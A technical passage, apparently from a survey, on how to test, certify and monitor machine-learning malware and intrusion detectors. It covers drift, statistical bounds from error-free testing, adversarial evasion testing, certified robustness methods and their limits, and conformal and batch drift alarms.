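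The size of the decline also depends on the kind of file. On Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, a detector trained on three months of data had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. A detector of malicious PDF files scored 0.97, but over only ten weeks, which may have been too short for much to change.

Good tests of this kind would remove the surprise that a detector gets worse with age, but they are less useful for predicting when it will. At the end of 2014 nobody had the apps of 2015 to 2018, so a developer could only have run the procedure on earlier years. That might have given fair warning of decline, but it couldn't have identified the months in which Drebin would do worst.

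### What a clean test can show

Even a perfectly representative test is finite. Suppose a model makes no errors in $n$ independent trials. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system makes no errors in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about $3/n$. If the true rate were any higher, a run without errors would happen less than 5% of the time. After 300 error-free trials, the bound is 1%. To support a false-positive rate below one in a million, a tester needs to run about 3 million harmless items without a false alarm. A single false alarm would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million.

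A company that logs 10 million events a day collects 3 million in a little over seven hours. But someone would have to establish that all of them were harmless, and near-identical events from one program are not independent trials. Other systems have too few events. An autonomous defender that made 1,000 decisions a day would need more than eight years to make 3 million. If its developers retrained it during that time, the earlier trials would be weaker evidence about the new model.

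Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the best-known argument about these limits. They were concerned with software for jobs such as flying aircraft, where a common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked what somebody with no prior opinion of a program should believe after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and derived

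$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours})=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Raising that chance to 95% would take 19,000 failure-free hours. An even chance of running a billion hours without a failure would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on, because the frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each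 caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. If a security product ran continuously on 8 million computers, about as many as crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, a single fault of this kind would cause about 1,600 errors a year.

A developer's good track record adds less confidence in its next product than one might expect. If the last $n$ products all met their reliability target, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

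Faster computers have since made long simulated tests much more practical. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted this but pointed out that the uncertainty then lies in the simulator and in the program that checks each answer. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the other evidence about it, and how much testing is feasible. Many security products have looser requirements than an aircraft, so ordinary testing can support useful claims. For example, showing that a product's false-positive rate is below one in 100,000 takes only about 300,000 trials without a false positive.

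### When an attacker chooses the inputs

These calculations assume that test inputs arise in the same way as inputs in use. This can be roughly true of false alarms, since the makers of harmless programs aren't usually trying to set off a detector, but it is much less likely to be true of misses.

Suppose one in 10 million variants of a malicious file would get past a detector. A test of 3 million random variants would find no misses about three times in four, and the tester would correctly conclude that the miss rate on random variants was below one in a million. An attacker who searched for and found a variant that gets through could send it to every target, and the detector would miss it every time. The $3/n$ bound applies to the average over random variants, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker who chooses the variant will succeed.

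Arp and colleagues regard it as mandatory for security research to make the attacker's search part of the test. In adversarial testing, the testers play the attacker. They first write down a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can change, and how many attempts are allowed. They then look for changed items that the model lets through, and check that each one would still do its harm, because broken malware doesn't count as a successful evasion. The result is the attacker's success rate for a stated amount of knowledge and effort. If the developers then change the model, the testers start again with knowledge of the change, as a real attacker might.

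Arp and colleagues recommend giving testers full knowledge of the model where possible. This follows the old cryptographic principle that a system should remain secure even if its design becomes public. They also want tests to cover every stage at which an attacker could interfere, including the collection of training data. Kan and colleagues describe deliberate attacks on a model as an artificial, worst-case form of concept drift. In their view, researchers need to correct the biases in ordinary tests before they can realistically judge defences against such attacks.

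Attack emulation tests the defences of a whole organisation. With permission, a team follows the steps of known intrusions on a test network or a restricted part of a real one, and records which steps the defences blocked, which they only reported, and which nobody noticed. Because the exercise includes every layer of the product and the people who respond to alerts, it can reveal where several layers miss the same step, which separate tests of each detector would not show.

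Results from only a few scenarios can still be misleading. The 2026 study of alert investigation by Tsegai and colleagues, for example, used a single attack scenario. More scenarios would help, but teams can only imitate techniques that somebody has already seen or thought of.

A random test that finds no errors puts an upper bound on the average error rate, whereas a successful adversarial test puts a lower bound on what real attackers can achieve. If testers get 40 of 500 malicious files past a detector, an attacker with the same means could do at least as well on those files. The testers may have failed with the other 460 only because they lacked time or skill. Arp and colleagues note that defences against attacks on learned models have often turned out less robust than hoped. A developer would need a proof to show that no change of a given kind, including those the testers never tried,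 would get a file past the detector.

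## The case for bounding errors by proof

When attackers find a way past a learned security model, its developers usually patch the model, and the attackers look for an attack that the patch doesn't cover. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from research on neural networks. Defenders trained models on inputs altered by one-step attacks, so attackers switched to attacks that take several steps. Defenders then tried defensive distillation, and attackers beat that too.

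Some researchers hope to end this cycle with certificates. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that a certificate can do so because it covers every change of a stated kind, including changes made by attacks not yet invented. A clean test bounds the error rate only on inputs like those tested.

Most certificates cover changes up to a certain size. Let $x$ be the list of a file's feature values and $x'$ the list after an attacker has changed the file. A common measure of the size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so changing one feature by 0.3 and another by 0.4 makes a change of size 0.5. A model $F$ has a certificate of radius $r$ at $x$ if somebody has proved that

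$$\|x'-x\|\le r \;\Rightarrow\; F(x')=F(x)$$

for every possible $x'$.

Certificates are most informative alongside attacks. Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 malicious test files, and its developers can certify 700 of those verdicts at radius $r$. The best known attack, limited to changes within $r$, gets 50 of the 900 past the detector. The number of files that the detector would flag despite every possible attack within $r$ is therefore between 700 and 850. A better attack could lower only the upper bound. Mangal and colleagues use the term "verified robust accuracy" for the share of test items that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate.

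### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for almost any model, because it needs only the model's verdicts. The defender makes many copies of a file's feature list, adds random noise to every feature in each copy, runs the model on all of them, and takes the majority verdict. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a noisy copy has probability $p$ of getting the majority verdict, and there are only two possible verdicts, the certified radius is

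$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. For $p=0.9$ it is 1.28, so with $\sigma=0.25$ the radius is about 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among all models that give the majority verdict to 90% of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary between malicious and harmless inputs is the easiest for an attacker to exploit. To make the vote even, the attacker has to move the file exactly $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ if the boundary is flat, and at least that far if it has any other shape.

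Adding more noise doesn't necessarily give a larger radius, because noise also hides the differences between malicious and harmless files. If doubling $\sigma$ to 0.5 lowered $p$ to 0.7, the radius would fall to 0.26. The defender has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies, so they use the lower end of a confidence interval. A certificate still has a chance of being wrong, usually at most one in a thousand.

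Accuracy can suffer too. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, note that an earlier attempt to use randomised smoothing on Windows malware made the detector significantly less accurate. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, report no such loss. Their design divides 2,381 features into groups of about 50. For each noisy copy, it sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds noise to 10% of the remaining features. It then takes a vote over 50 copies. To get a cautious value of $p$ for the formula, it uses the Wilson score interval, a standard way to estimate the range of a proportion. With 90 votes out of 100 and $\sigma=0.3$, the radius is a little over 0.2. With only 50 copies, the radius can't reach 0.3 even if the vote is unanimous.

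On unaltered files, the smoothed detector was 99.81% accurate and the ordinary one 99.75%. Giri and colleagues then disguised the malware with PyMetaEngine, which rewrites a file's instructions without changing what the file does. The ordinary detector caught 99.80% of the disguised malware and the smoothed one 99.86%. The detectors differed substantially only when artificial noise was also added to the features. At the lowest noise level, the ordinary detector caught 94.77% and the smoothed one 99.86%. The experiment is weak evidence that smoothing stops evasion, because the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise and nobody had built working malware with those noisy feature values.

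A more serious problem is that the certificate's formula assumes noise on every feature, but in this design only about 8% of the features in each copy receive any. Suppose a model flags a file whenever one particular feature is below 1, and a malicious file has a value of 0.999. Setting the feature to zero leaves the file flagged, and noise pushes the value above 1 in only about 4% of copies. Around 48 of the 50 copies therefore vote "malicious", and the formula gives a radius of more than 0.2. But if the attacker raises the feature by just 0.002, about three-quarters of the copies will vote "harmless". With this kind of noise, the radius doesn't prove that smaller changes will leave the result the same, though it may still be a useful measure of stability.

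### Voting over parts of a file

Another kind of vote uses no random noise. The defender cuts a file into separate parts, has a model judge each part without seeing the others, and takes the majority verdict. An attacker who rewrites one part can change at most one vote. Suppose the model judges 15 of 20 parts malicious and five harmless. If the attacker rewrites any four parts, at least 11 votes will still be for malicious, whatever the new contents are. Rewriting a fifth could produce a tie. In general, if the original vote is $a$ to $b$, rewriting any $k$ parts cannot change the verdict as long as $2k<a-b$.

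This certificate suits files better than a numerical radius because it limits how much of the file an attacker can change, rather than how far each number moves. If each part is 100 kilobytes, overwriting 300 continuous kilobytes touches at most four parts, so the 15-to-5 verdict is safe. Giri and colleagues list two such designs from 2023. Saha and colleagues certified a detector against changes to one continuous run of bytes, and Gibert and colleagues certified one against patches and data added at the end.

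In the simple version described here, the guarantee doesn't cover added data. An attacker who appended 11 harmless-looking parts would win the vote 16 to 15 without changing the original 20. Inserting a single byte near the start could also shift the contents of every later part. A designer has to deal with each of these changes separately. The model must also judge each part alone, so it may miss malware that depends on two distant pieces of code if neither looks suspicious by itself.

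### Detectors that added content cannot reassure

Padding malware with harmless-looking content, as in Hoffman's account, doesn't work against a monotonic model. The model's score never falls when a feature's value rises, so an attacker who can only add content can't make the file look less suspicious.

Gimenez and colleagues set out two conditions for guaranteeing that a detector will still flag a file after an attacker alters it. First, none of the attacker's possible alterations may lower any feature. Second, the model must be monotonic, which means that if every feature in list $v$ is at least as large as in list $u$, then $f(u)\le f(v)$. Every feature of the altered file is then at least as high as in the original, so its score is too, and if the detector flags the original, it also flags the altered file. This holds for any number of alterations of any size.

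Many standard features fail the first condition. For example, if 30% of the bytes in a 200-kilobyte file are zeros, an attacker can reduce that share to 6% without removing anything, by adding 800 kilobytes of text with no zeros. The number of zeros would not change. Gimenez and colleagues therefore hand-picked 40 features that are difficult to lower without a program's source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions.

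The guarantee greatly reduced accuracy. Gimenez and colleagues trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs and tested them on malware from 550 other families. They also ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had correctly flagged. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one. EMBER is a general-purpose feature set of the kind described earlier.

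| Detector | Features | Ranking score | Resisted all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Decision trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic decision trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |

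Of the models in this table, only the monotonic trees have a proof that covers untested attacks. With the same 40 features, requiring the trees to be monotonic raised the share of pairs they ranked wrongly from about 8% to 24%. Most of the improvement in resistance came from the choice of features. The ordinary neural network also resisted every attack without a proof, so a test with 200 files can't show how much protection the proof adds.

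Gimenez and colleagues designed ERDALT to recover the lost accuracy. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to one Windows function, CreateFile, with calls to a near-equivalent, CreateFileEx. Replacing three of five calls lowers the CreateFile count from five to two, which breaks the rule that features never fall. But the CreateFileEx count rises from zero to three, so the sum of the two counts stays at five, and a monotonic model can safely use that sum. ERDALT learns such sums from examples of attacks. Its first layer combines the features so that no known attack lowers any of the results, and the layers above it are monotonic.

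This would be a proof if the training examples included every effect that an attack can have on the features. Gimenez and colleagues don't assume that the examples do, and they describe ERDALT as only empirically robust. A simpler method did about as well in their tests. They discarded every feature that any of 1,033 example attacks had lowered and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. The forest had a ranking score of 95.2% and resisted all the attacks.

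### Checking a network with a solver

For a small neural network, a defender can use a program called a solver to search for a change to the input that would alter the verdict. Given a lower and an upper limit for each feature, the solver either finds such a change within those limits, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes the use of one such solver, Marabou, outside security, and reports that Marabou always reached an answer on networks with a single layer of 10 neurons.

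Larger networks are much harder to verify. In a common type of network, each neuron is either on, passing its input along, or off, outputting zero. Once the solver fixes which neurons are on, it only has to solve a system of linear equations and inequalities, which computers can do efficiently. But 10 neurons have 1,024 on-off patterns, and every extra neuron doubles the number. Good solvers rule out many patterns at once, but they can't always avoid this growth. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, so a harmful change is quick to check once found, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network.

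Computing time severely limits these proofs in practice. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2021 competition in which leading methods could take five minutes per input to settle up to 80% of cases on a small image classifier. At five minutes per file, checking a million files a day would require about 3,500 machines running around the clock.

Faster methods sometimes fail to certify a robust model. Interval bound propagation, for example, calculates the range of values that each layer could produce. If $a$ lies between 1 and 2, it may calculate a range of −1 to 1 for $a-a$, which is always zero, because it treats the two appearances of $a$ as unrelated. These overestimates build up from layer to layer until the final range is too wide to prove anything. Developers can reduce the problem by training the network to be easy to certify, which Mangal and colleagues consider the most promising approach.

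*NNV3* (2026), a paper on neural-network verification, cites a case study in which Robinette and colleagues applied the technique to malware detectors. Small intrusion detectors are also well suited to it, because the limits on each feature can reflect what an attacker can do. For example, an attacker may be able to pad and delay packets but not make them arrive before they were sent. A solver could check whether the detector still flags a malicious connection under every permitted combination of padding and delay, however large.

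### Proofs about hand-written rules

Formal checking is easier when people wrote the detection logic themselves. In *Bridging Threat Models and Detections*, Prelipcean and Dima (2025) compared detection rules with attack trees, which are diagrams that show which steps an attacker must take, which are alternatives, and which must happen in a fixed order. Their software turned the tree and the rules into models of every possible sequence of events, then checked whether the rules covered every sequence in the tree. A stricter check also showed whether the rules responded to sequences outside the tree.

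Prelipcean and Dima applied this to eight real attack campaigns, starting each time from rules in a commercial product. For the BlackCat ransomware, the product had five separate alerts for signs such as unusual remote logins and deleted backups, with nothing connecting them. The check revealed gaps in coverage, and they used the results to improve the rules.

Comparison time depended mostly on how freely the attacker could order the steps. If 19 steps can happen in any order, there are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, possible combinations of completed steps. The faster of the two comparison methods handled this case in 9 seconds and the slower one in about four minutes. When the same event could appear at two points in the tree, the faster method took four and a half minutes and the slower one more than two hours. When 19 steps had a fixed order, the comparison took well under a second.

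These proofs give complete answers about the logic that combines the signs, which is more than anyone can usually prove about a large learned model. But they assume that the product recognises each step when it happens. If a learned model decides whether a process looks suspicious, the proofs don't account for its mistakes. Prelipcean and Dima also state that the method doesn't cover attacks missing from the tree, including those that exploit previously unknown flaws.

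### Certified and wrong

A certificate proves that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct. This is the central objection of Cullen and colleagues. They describe a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently, and the model may already have misclassified the present input. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer, with the same 75% support, for every possible input. The classifier is useless, but randomised smoothing will certify all of its answers.

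The same thing can happen with an otherwise good detector. Suppose an attacker hides malware in a large, genuine installer, and 18 of its 20 parts look harmless. The verdict would stay "harmless" even if any seven parts were corrupted, so its certificate is stronger than the one for the correct 15-to-5 verdict in the earlier example. An analyst who used certificates to decide which files to trust would give this file too little attention.

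Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend withholding certificates from anyone without trusted access to the model. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other defences. That is a reasonable concern about marketing, but it isn't evidence that certified models are easier to attack when other defences stay in place.

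Mangal and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that if a model has a certificate of radius $r$ for the input it receives, that input can't be the result of a successful attack limited to changes of size $r$. The original input would lie within $r$ of the altered one, so the model would have given both the same verdict.

The two results are compatible. Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker stays within the radius, whereas Cullen and colleagues consider attackers who may go beyond it and reach an input where the model's wrong answer is stable. Mangal and colleagues' result also covers only errors caused by the attacker's change. If the model would have passed the original malware, the certificate is valid but the malware still gets through. Verified robust accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct verdicts, but a defender can calculate it only for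 test files with known labels. The figure applies to new files only if they resemble the test files.

### Why a small radius suits images better than malware

Limits on the size of a change make sense for images, because an attacker often wants the altered picture to look normal to a person. With malicious programs, Gimenez and colleagues point out that the attacker only needs the program to keep working, so the size of the change hardly matters. Free tools can add sections to a program automatically, and an attacker can expand a file to several times its original length.

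A small numerical radius may not cover the smallest useful change. Many features are counts, such as the number of imported functions. If these keep their original units, adding one import is a change of size 1, more than three times the largest radius that Giri and colleagues' design could give with 50 copies and noise of 0.3. Small changes to many features also add up quickly. Raising each of 2,381 features by 0.0062 moves the input a Euclidean distance of more than 0.3.

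Much of the region that a certificate covers may contain no real programs. The number of sections in a file must be a whole number, and adding an imported function also changes the file's size and byte counts. A defender could therefore sacrifice a lot of accuracy to protect against feature lists that no attacker could turn into a working file.

Some critics add that real attackers seldom use gradient methods, which draw on a model's internal calculations to find the most effective change to its input. Gimenez and colleagues give a technical reason to expect this with malware. The software that turns a program into features doesn't work in reverse, so an attacker who has calculated an ideal list of features may have no way to build a program that matches it. Attacks on actual programs almost always treat the detector as a black box, trying changes and checking its verdict. This argument is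 about what is practical and does not rest on a survey of what criminals do.

Even if the claim is true, it is a weaker objection to certificates than it appears, because a valid certificate covers every change within its radius, whether the attacker found it with gradients, by trial and error, or by luck. It is a stronger objection to empirical defences that developers have tested only against gradient attacks. The main problem for certificates is that the changes attackers find by simpler means may be far outside the radius.

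Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement. If slight changes to a few features reverse a detector's classification, the detector is probably relying on something that has little to do with malice. They also argue that methods developed for small numerical changes have helped researchers handle other kinds of change, such as image rotation, where researchers have limited the angle instead of the change to each pixel.

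This is a good reason to reject a detector that fails the requirement, but a much weaker reason to trust one that passes. Mangal and colleagues also argue that accuracy needn't suffer, but their argument is less convincing for malware than for images. They assume that inputs with different correct labels are always at least $2r$ apart. That appears to hold in standard image collections, but an attacker can add a small malicious component to a genuine program, and the two versions may have very similar features.

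### Guarantees for every input

The monotonic detector avoids many of these problems because its guarantee applies to every file and isn't limited to a radius. Other properties can also be guaranteed for all inputs. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) developed a method for training a model to satisfy several at once. They point out that local robustness measured on most of today's inputs may not hold after distribution shift, whereas a property proved for all inputs still will.

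One property that can be proved about a classifier limits how much its score can change when an attacker sets a particular feature to any value. Another applies to features that are easy for an attacker to change. If the model is at least, say, 98% confident that an item is malicious, no change to these features can make it classify the item as harmless. The model can still use them in uncertain cases, so it keeps some of the accuracy it would lose by discarding them.

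Training alternates between finding violations of a required property and repairing them. In one example, a model scores websites on how likely they are to be secretly using visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. These sites often run many background tasks, called web workers, so the score should never fall as the number of workers rises. A verifier finds two sites that are identical except that the first has one worker and the second has three, yet the model gives the first a higher score. The training software adds the constraint that the first score may not exceed the second, adjusts the model, and runs the verifier again. It stops when the verifier proves that no such pair exists.

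Chen and colleagues trained a detector of spam accounts on Twitter to satisfy five properties. Compared with an ordinary model, its true-positive rate was 5.4% lower and its false-positive rate 0.1% higher. This loss is much smaller than that of Gimenez and colleagues' monotonic trees, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. An increase of this size in the false-positive rate would still double the number of false alarms from the detector in the earlier base-rate example, which had a rate of 0.1%.

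These properties restrict attackers to more expensive methods of evasion. Chen and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a Twitter account should never look more suspicious because it has more followers. A spammer can still look less suspicious by buying an account with a large following, but that costs more than using a new one. The amount of protection depends on the price of such accounts, which the proof can't determine and which may fall.

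### What a useful guarantee would include

A useful guarantee for a malware detector would cover changes to working files, not only to the numbers extracted from them. For example, it might be that once the detector has flagged a program, adding any amount of code, data or imported functions will not make it pass. The proof would have to include the software that extracts the features, because the guarantee would fail if a feature's value fell unexpectedly when something was added. It would also have to cover combinations of changes, since attackers can make several, one after another.

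The developer would need to publish the detector's true-positive rate at a tolerable false-positive rate, measured on files newer than its training data. Without those figures, a buyer couldn't tell a useful certified detector from one that flags every file, which attackers also can't evade. The assumptions about attackers should be specific enough that somebody can notice when they stop being true. For example, Gimenez and colleagues' proof assumes that attackers can't remove imported functions from a program, which is plausible for criminals who rent finished malware but not for those who write their own.

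By this standard, Gimenez and colleagues' monotonic detector has the right kind of guarantee but is too inaccurate to use on its own. A company could use one as an additional layer, with a threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare, and let a more accurate model catch what it misses. If the product blocks a file when either layer flags it, the guarantee still applies to every file that the monotonic layer flags. The guarantee doesn't help with a new malware family that the monotonic layer misses in its original form, because the proof covers only alterations to files that the layer already flags.

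## The case for monitoring, abstaining and retraining

Many engineers who run security products accept that neither tests nor proofs will cover every new threat. They think developers don't have to predict each failure if the system can detect in time that an input is unlike its training data. The system can then abstain, and its developers can retrain the model on the new inputs.

In 2026, a detector trained on files from 2025 might receive malware written in an unfamiliar programming language and still give it a confident score. A monitor that compares the file with earlier ones could hold it for an analyst, even if nobody foresaw the new language.

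### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Concept drift can be sudden, as when a company installs a new operating system and normal activity changes overnight. In gradual drift, an old pattern becomes rarer as a new one replaces it, as when malware writers move one by one to a new tool for disguising files. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns, such as a burst of payroll activity at the end of each month.

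*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reports that sudden drift is the easiest to detect. A monitor that compares each month only with the one before can miss gradual drift. If the share of files with some property rises by two percentage points a month, no monthly change looks alarming, but the total rise after two years is 48 points. Comparing new files with the original training data as well would reveal the change. For recurring drift, *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) describes keeping separate models for patterns that have appeared before.

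A change in the inputs doesn't always make a model worse, because normal activity may look different and still be easy to tell from an attack. It is more dangerous when a model gets worse without a visible change in the inputs. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a new malware family that has the same features as harmless apps. The model will misclassify it even if the overall mix of features hasn't changed, so a monitor that tracks only features would miss the error.

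### Why accuracy gives a late warning

The most direct way to notice that a detector is getting worse is to measure its accuracy every week and raise an alarm when it falls. Berruz Chungata and colleagues consider such alarms more reliable than ones based on the inputs alone, but say that defenders usually lack the labels to calculate accuracy. Finding out whether a file is malicious can take weeks.

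If a detector receives 1,000 malicious files a day and its true-positive rate falls from 95% to 70% on 1 March, it misses 250 more files a day. If reliable labels take four weeks, no measurement based on them can reveal the fall until 29 March, after 7,000 extra misses. Even then, the measured rate may be too high, because analysts mostly investigate alarms, and the files that the detector missed are therefore the least likely to have a correct label.

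### Ranking how unusual an item is

Conformal evaluation estimates whether an existing detector's verdict on a new item can be trusted, and gives a warning without waiting for the item's label. It doesn't change the verdict. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) applied it to malware, and Barbero and colleagues later developed a faster version, Transcendent.

The developers first set aside some labelled items, called calibration items, that the detector doesn't train on. They also choose a score for how unusual an item is for its class. With a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, the score can be the share of trees that disagree with the verdict.

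Now suppose the detector judges a new file harmless, but 28% of the trees disagree. The evaluator compares this score with the scores of $n$ harmless calibration items. If $k$ of them are at least as unusual as the new file, then

$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

Two of the 99 calibration items are at least as unusual as this file, so $p$ is 3/100, or 0.03. A rule that abstains whenever $p$ is 0.05 or less would therefore abstain on it.

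The added 1 counts the new file itself. Barbero and colleagues leave it out, which would give 2/99 here. The difference is small when there are many calibration items. Their software also sets a separate threshold for each class instead of using a fixed 5% rule. It searches for the pair of thresholds that gives the best F1 score on the verdicts it keeps while rejecting fewer than 15% of all verdicts.

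### What the 5% guarantee covers

The 5% rule comes with a mathematical guarantee if the new file and the calibration items are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new file then has the same chance of taking any place in a ranking of all 100 from most to least unusual. Its chance of being among the top five is 5%, and ties can only lower the chance that the rule rejects it. In general, for any threshold $\varepsilon$,

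$$P(p\le\varepsilon)\le\varepsilon$$

The guarantee limits how often the system abstains on familiar items. It doesn't limit how many of the remaining verdicts are wrong or ensure that an unfamiliar item will get a low $p$.

Drift breaks the condition, because next year's files are not a random draw from the same pile as this year's. The mathematics then no longer determines the abstention rate, which might be 40% or 1%, although a rising rate is still a useful warning. An adaptive attacker breaks the condition on purpose, by trying many variants of a file and sending one that looks ordinary.

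Barbero and colleagues know that drift violates exchangeability, and they treat a low $p$ as a sign of that violation. This use of the method is sensible, but it means the case for the method as a drift detector has to come from experiments. They also tested a rival method that relied on the original guarantee, and it couldn't separate good verdicts from bad ones on drifting Android data.

How well this works depends on how the developers score unusualness. For a linear detector, Barbero and colleagues describe the option of treating an app as more unusual the closer it is to the boundary between harmless and malicious. A very strange app that lands far on the harmless side would then count as typical.

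### Five years of Android apps

Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent with Drebin in the same time-ordered way as Kan and colleagues, on about 259,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They used only the 2014 apps for training and calibration.

The original Transcend method would have needed a new model for every training item, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of computing. The simplest version of Transcendent, which uses one set of calibration items, took 11.5 hours. It raised the area under time for F1 from 0.44 for all verdicts to 0.76 for the ones it kept. A second version divides the training data into ten parts and trains ten models, each leaving out a different part for calibration. It keeps a verdict if the verdict passes more than half of the ten checks. This version raised the figure from 0.48 for all verdicts to 0.95 for the ones it kept. When Barbero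 and colleagues instead set thresholds on the detector's own probabilities, the best figure was 0.53.

These improvements are large, but they cover only the apps on which the system made a decision. The evaluators handed on an average of 26 apps a day without a decision, nearly a fifth of the roughly 142 apps per day in the five-year collection.

For two of Barbero and colleagues' versions, F1 on the rejected apps was zero. This shows only that the rejected apps included no malware that the detector, Drebin, had caught, because F1 ignores harmless apps that a detector correctly passes. About 10% of the apps were malicious, so at least four in ten of the rejected ones must have been harmless, and Drebin may have been right about many of those. Barbero and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that these versions rejected only apps that Drebin would have misclassified.

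Barbero and colleagues found similar benefits on Windows programs and PDF files. When a surge of unfamiliar malware arrived in the sixth month of the Windows test, the evaluator rejected more files and let no extra errors through. These results support the method more strongly than the first Transcend experiments did, because Jordaney and colleagues had imitated drift by joining two separate Android collections. Barbero and colleagues found that this made the change unusually large and probably easier to detect.

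### Alarms for a whole batch

Conformal evaluation tests one item at a time, whereas a drift alarm tests for a change across many items, so the two can disagree. If one common type of file doubles its share of the traffic, every file may look familiar even though the mixture has changed.

Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared three alarms that work from features alone. They sorted malware by date and divided it into batches of 50.

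The first alarm uses a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary around most of the items in a batch. The alarm goes off if the ratio of items outside the boundary to items inside changes by more than a set amount in the next batch. With a limit of 0.2, a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 would trigger it.

The k-means alarm groups similar items in each pair of neighbouring batches into clusters. It then calculates how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. A large change in that figure from one pair to the next counts as drift.

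The last alarm uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar items are within batches and between them. If $A$ and $B$ are the batches and $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity of two items, then roughly

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\bar{k}(A,A)+\bar{k}(B,B)-2\,\bar{k}(A,B)$$

If the average similarity is 0.8 within each batch but 0.5 between them, the result is 0.6. If the batches come from the same source, the result should be near zero. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the software shuffles the items between the batches many times and recalculates the result each time.

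Berruz Chungata and colleagues retrained a classifier whenever an alarm went off. The table gives average results for a small neural network, with each alarm at a medium setting.

| When retraining happened | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| After a one-class support vector machine alarm | 94.9% | 65% |
| After a k-means alarm | 94.8% | 58% |
| After a maximum mean discrepancy alarm | 93.8% | 69% |
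| Every batch | 96.7% | None |

The alarms preserved most of the benefit of constant retraining with far fewer new models. But the task was much easier than detecting malware in practice. Each classifier only had to tell one of five Android malware families from another, with no harmless apps in the data. Each alarm also watched a stream from a single family, so somebody had already sorted the files by family. In a company, malware from many families would arrive among a much larger number of harmless files, and a change in one family could be too small to notice.

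The accuracy figures are optimistic too. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the test data, which they say gives an upper bound on performance, and they chose the alarm settings after seeing the accuracy each one produced. Although the alarm needs no labels, retraining does, and in these tests the labels arrived almost at once. Each new model was trained on 30 labelled files from a batch and tested on the next 20 from the same batch.

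### Comparing the rules that a model learns

An alarm is more useful to an analyst if it shows what has changed. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) trained a new decision tree on the Windows files from each period and compared the trees' rules. They used the EMBER2024 data but kept only ten of its 2,568 features, because adding more did not improve accuracy.

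Suppose one rule assigns a file to a certain family if its bytes are very random and it imports few libraries. The method divides one point among the conditions in each rule, so randomness and library imports get half a point each. Adding the points from every rule gives a profile of the features the tree uses. If the profiles from two successive periods correlate poorly, the family has probably changed, and the analyst can see which features gained or lost weight.

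Kalný and colleagues tested whether such changes were associated with lower accuracy in the next period. The most reliable setup, which used two-month periods and the correlation between profiles, was the only one in which greater drift accompanied greater accuracy loss for every pair of families. None of the methods tested, including Transcendent, was best for every pair. The tree-based method needs labelled files from each period, so it is better suited to explaining a change afterwards than to detecting it quickly.

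### Retraining and the price of labels

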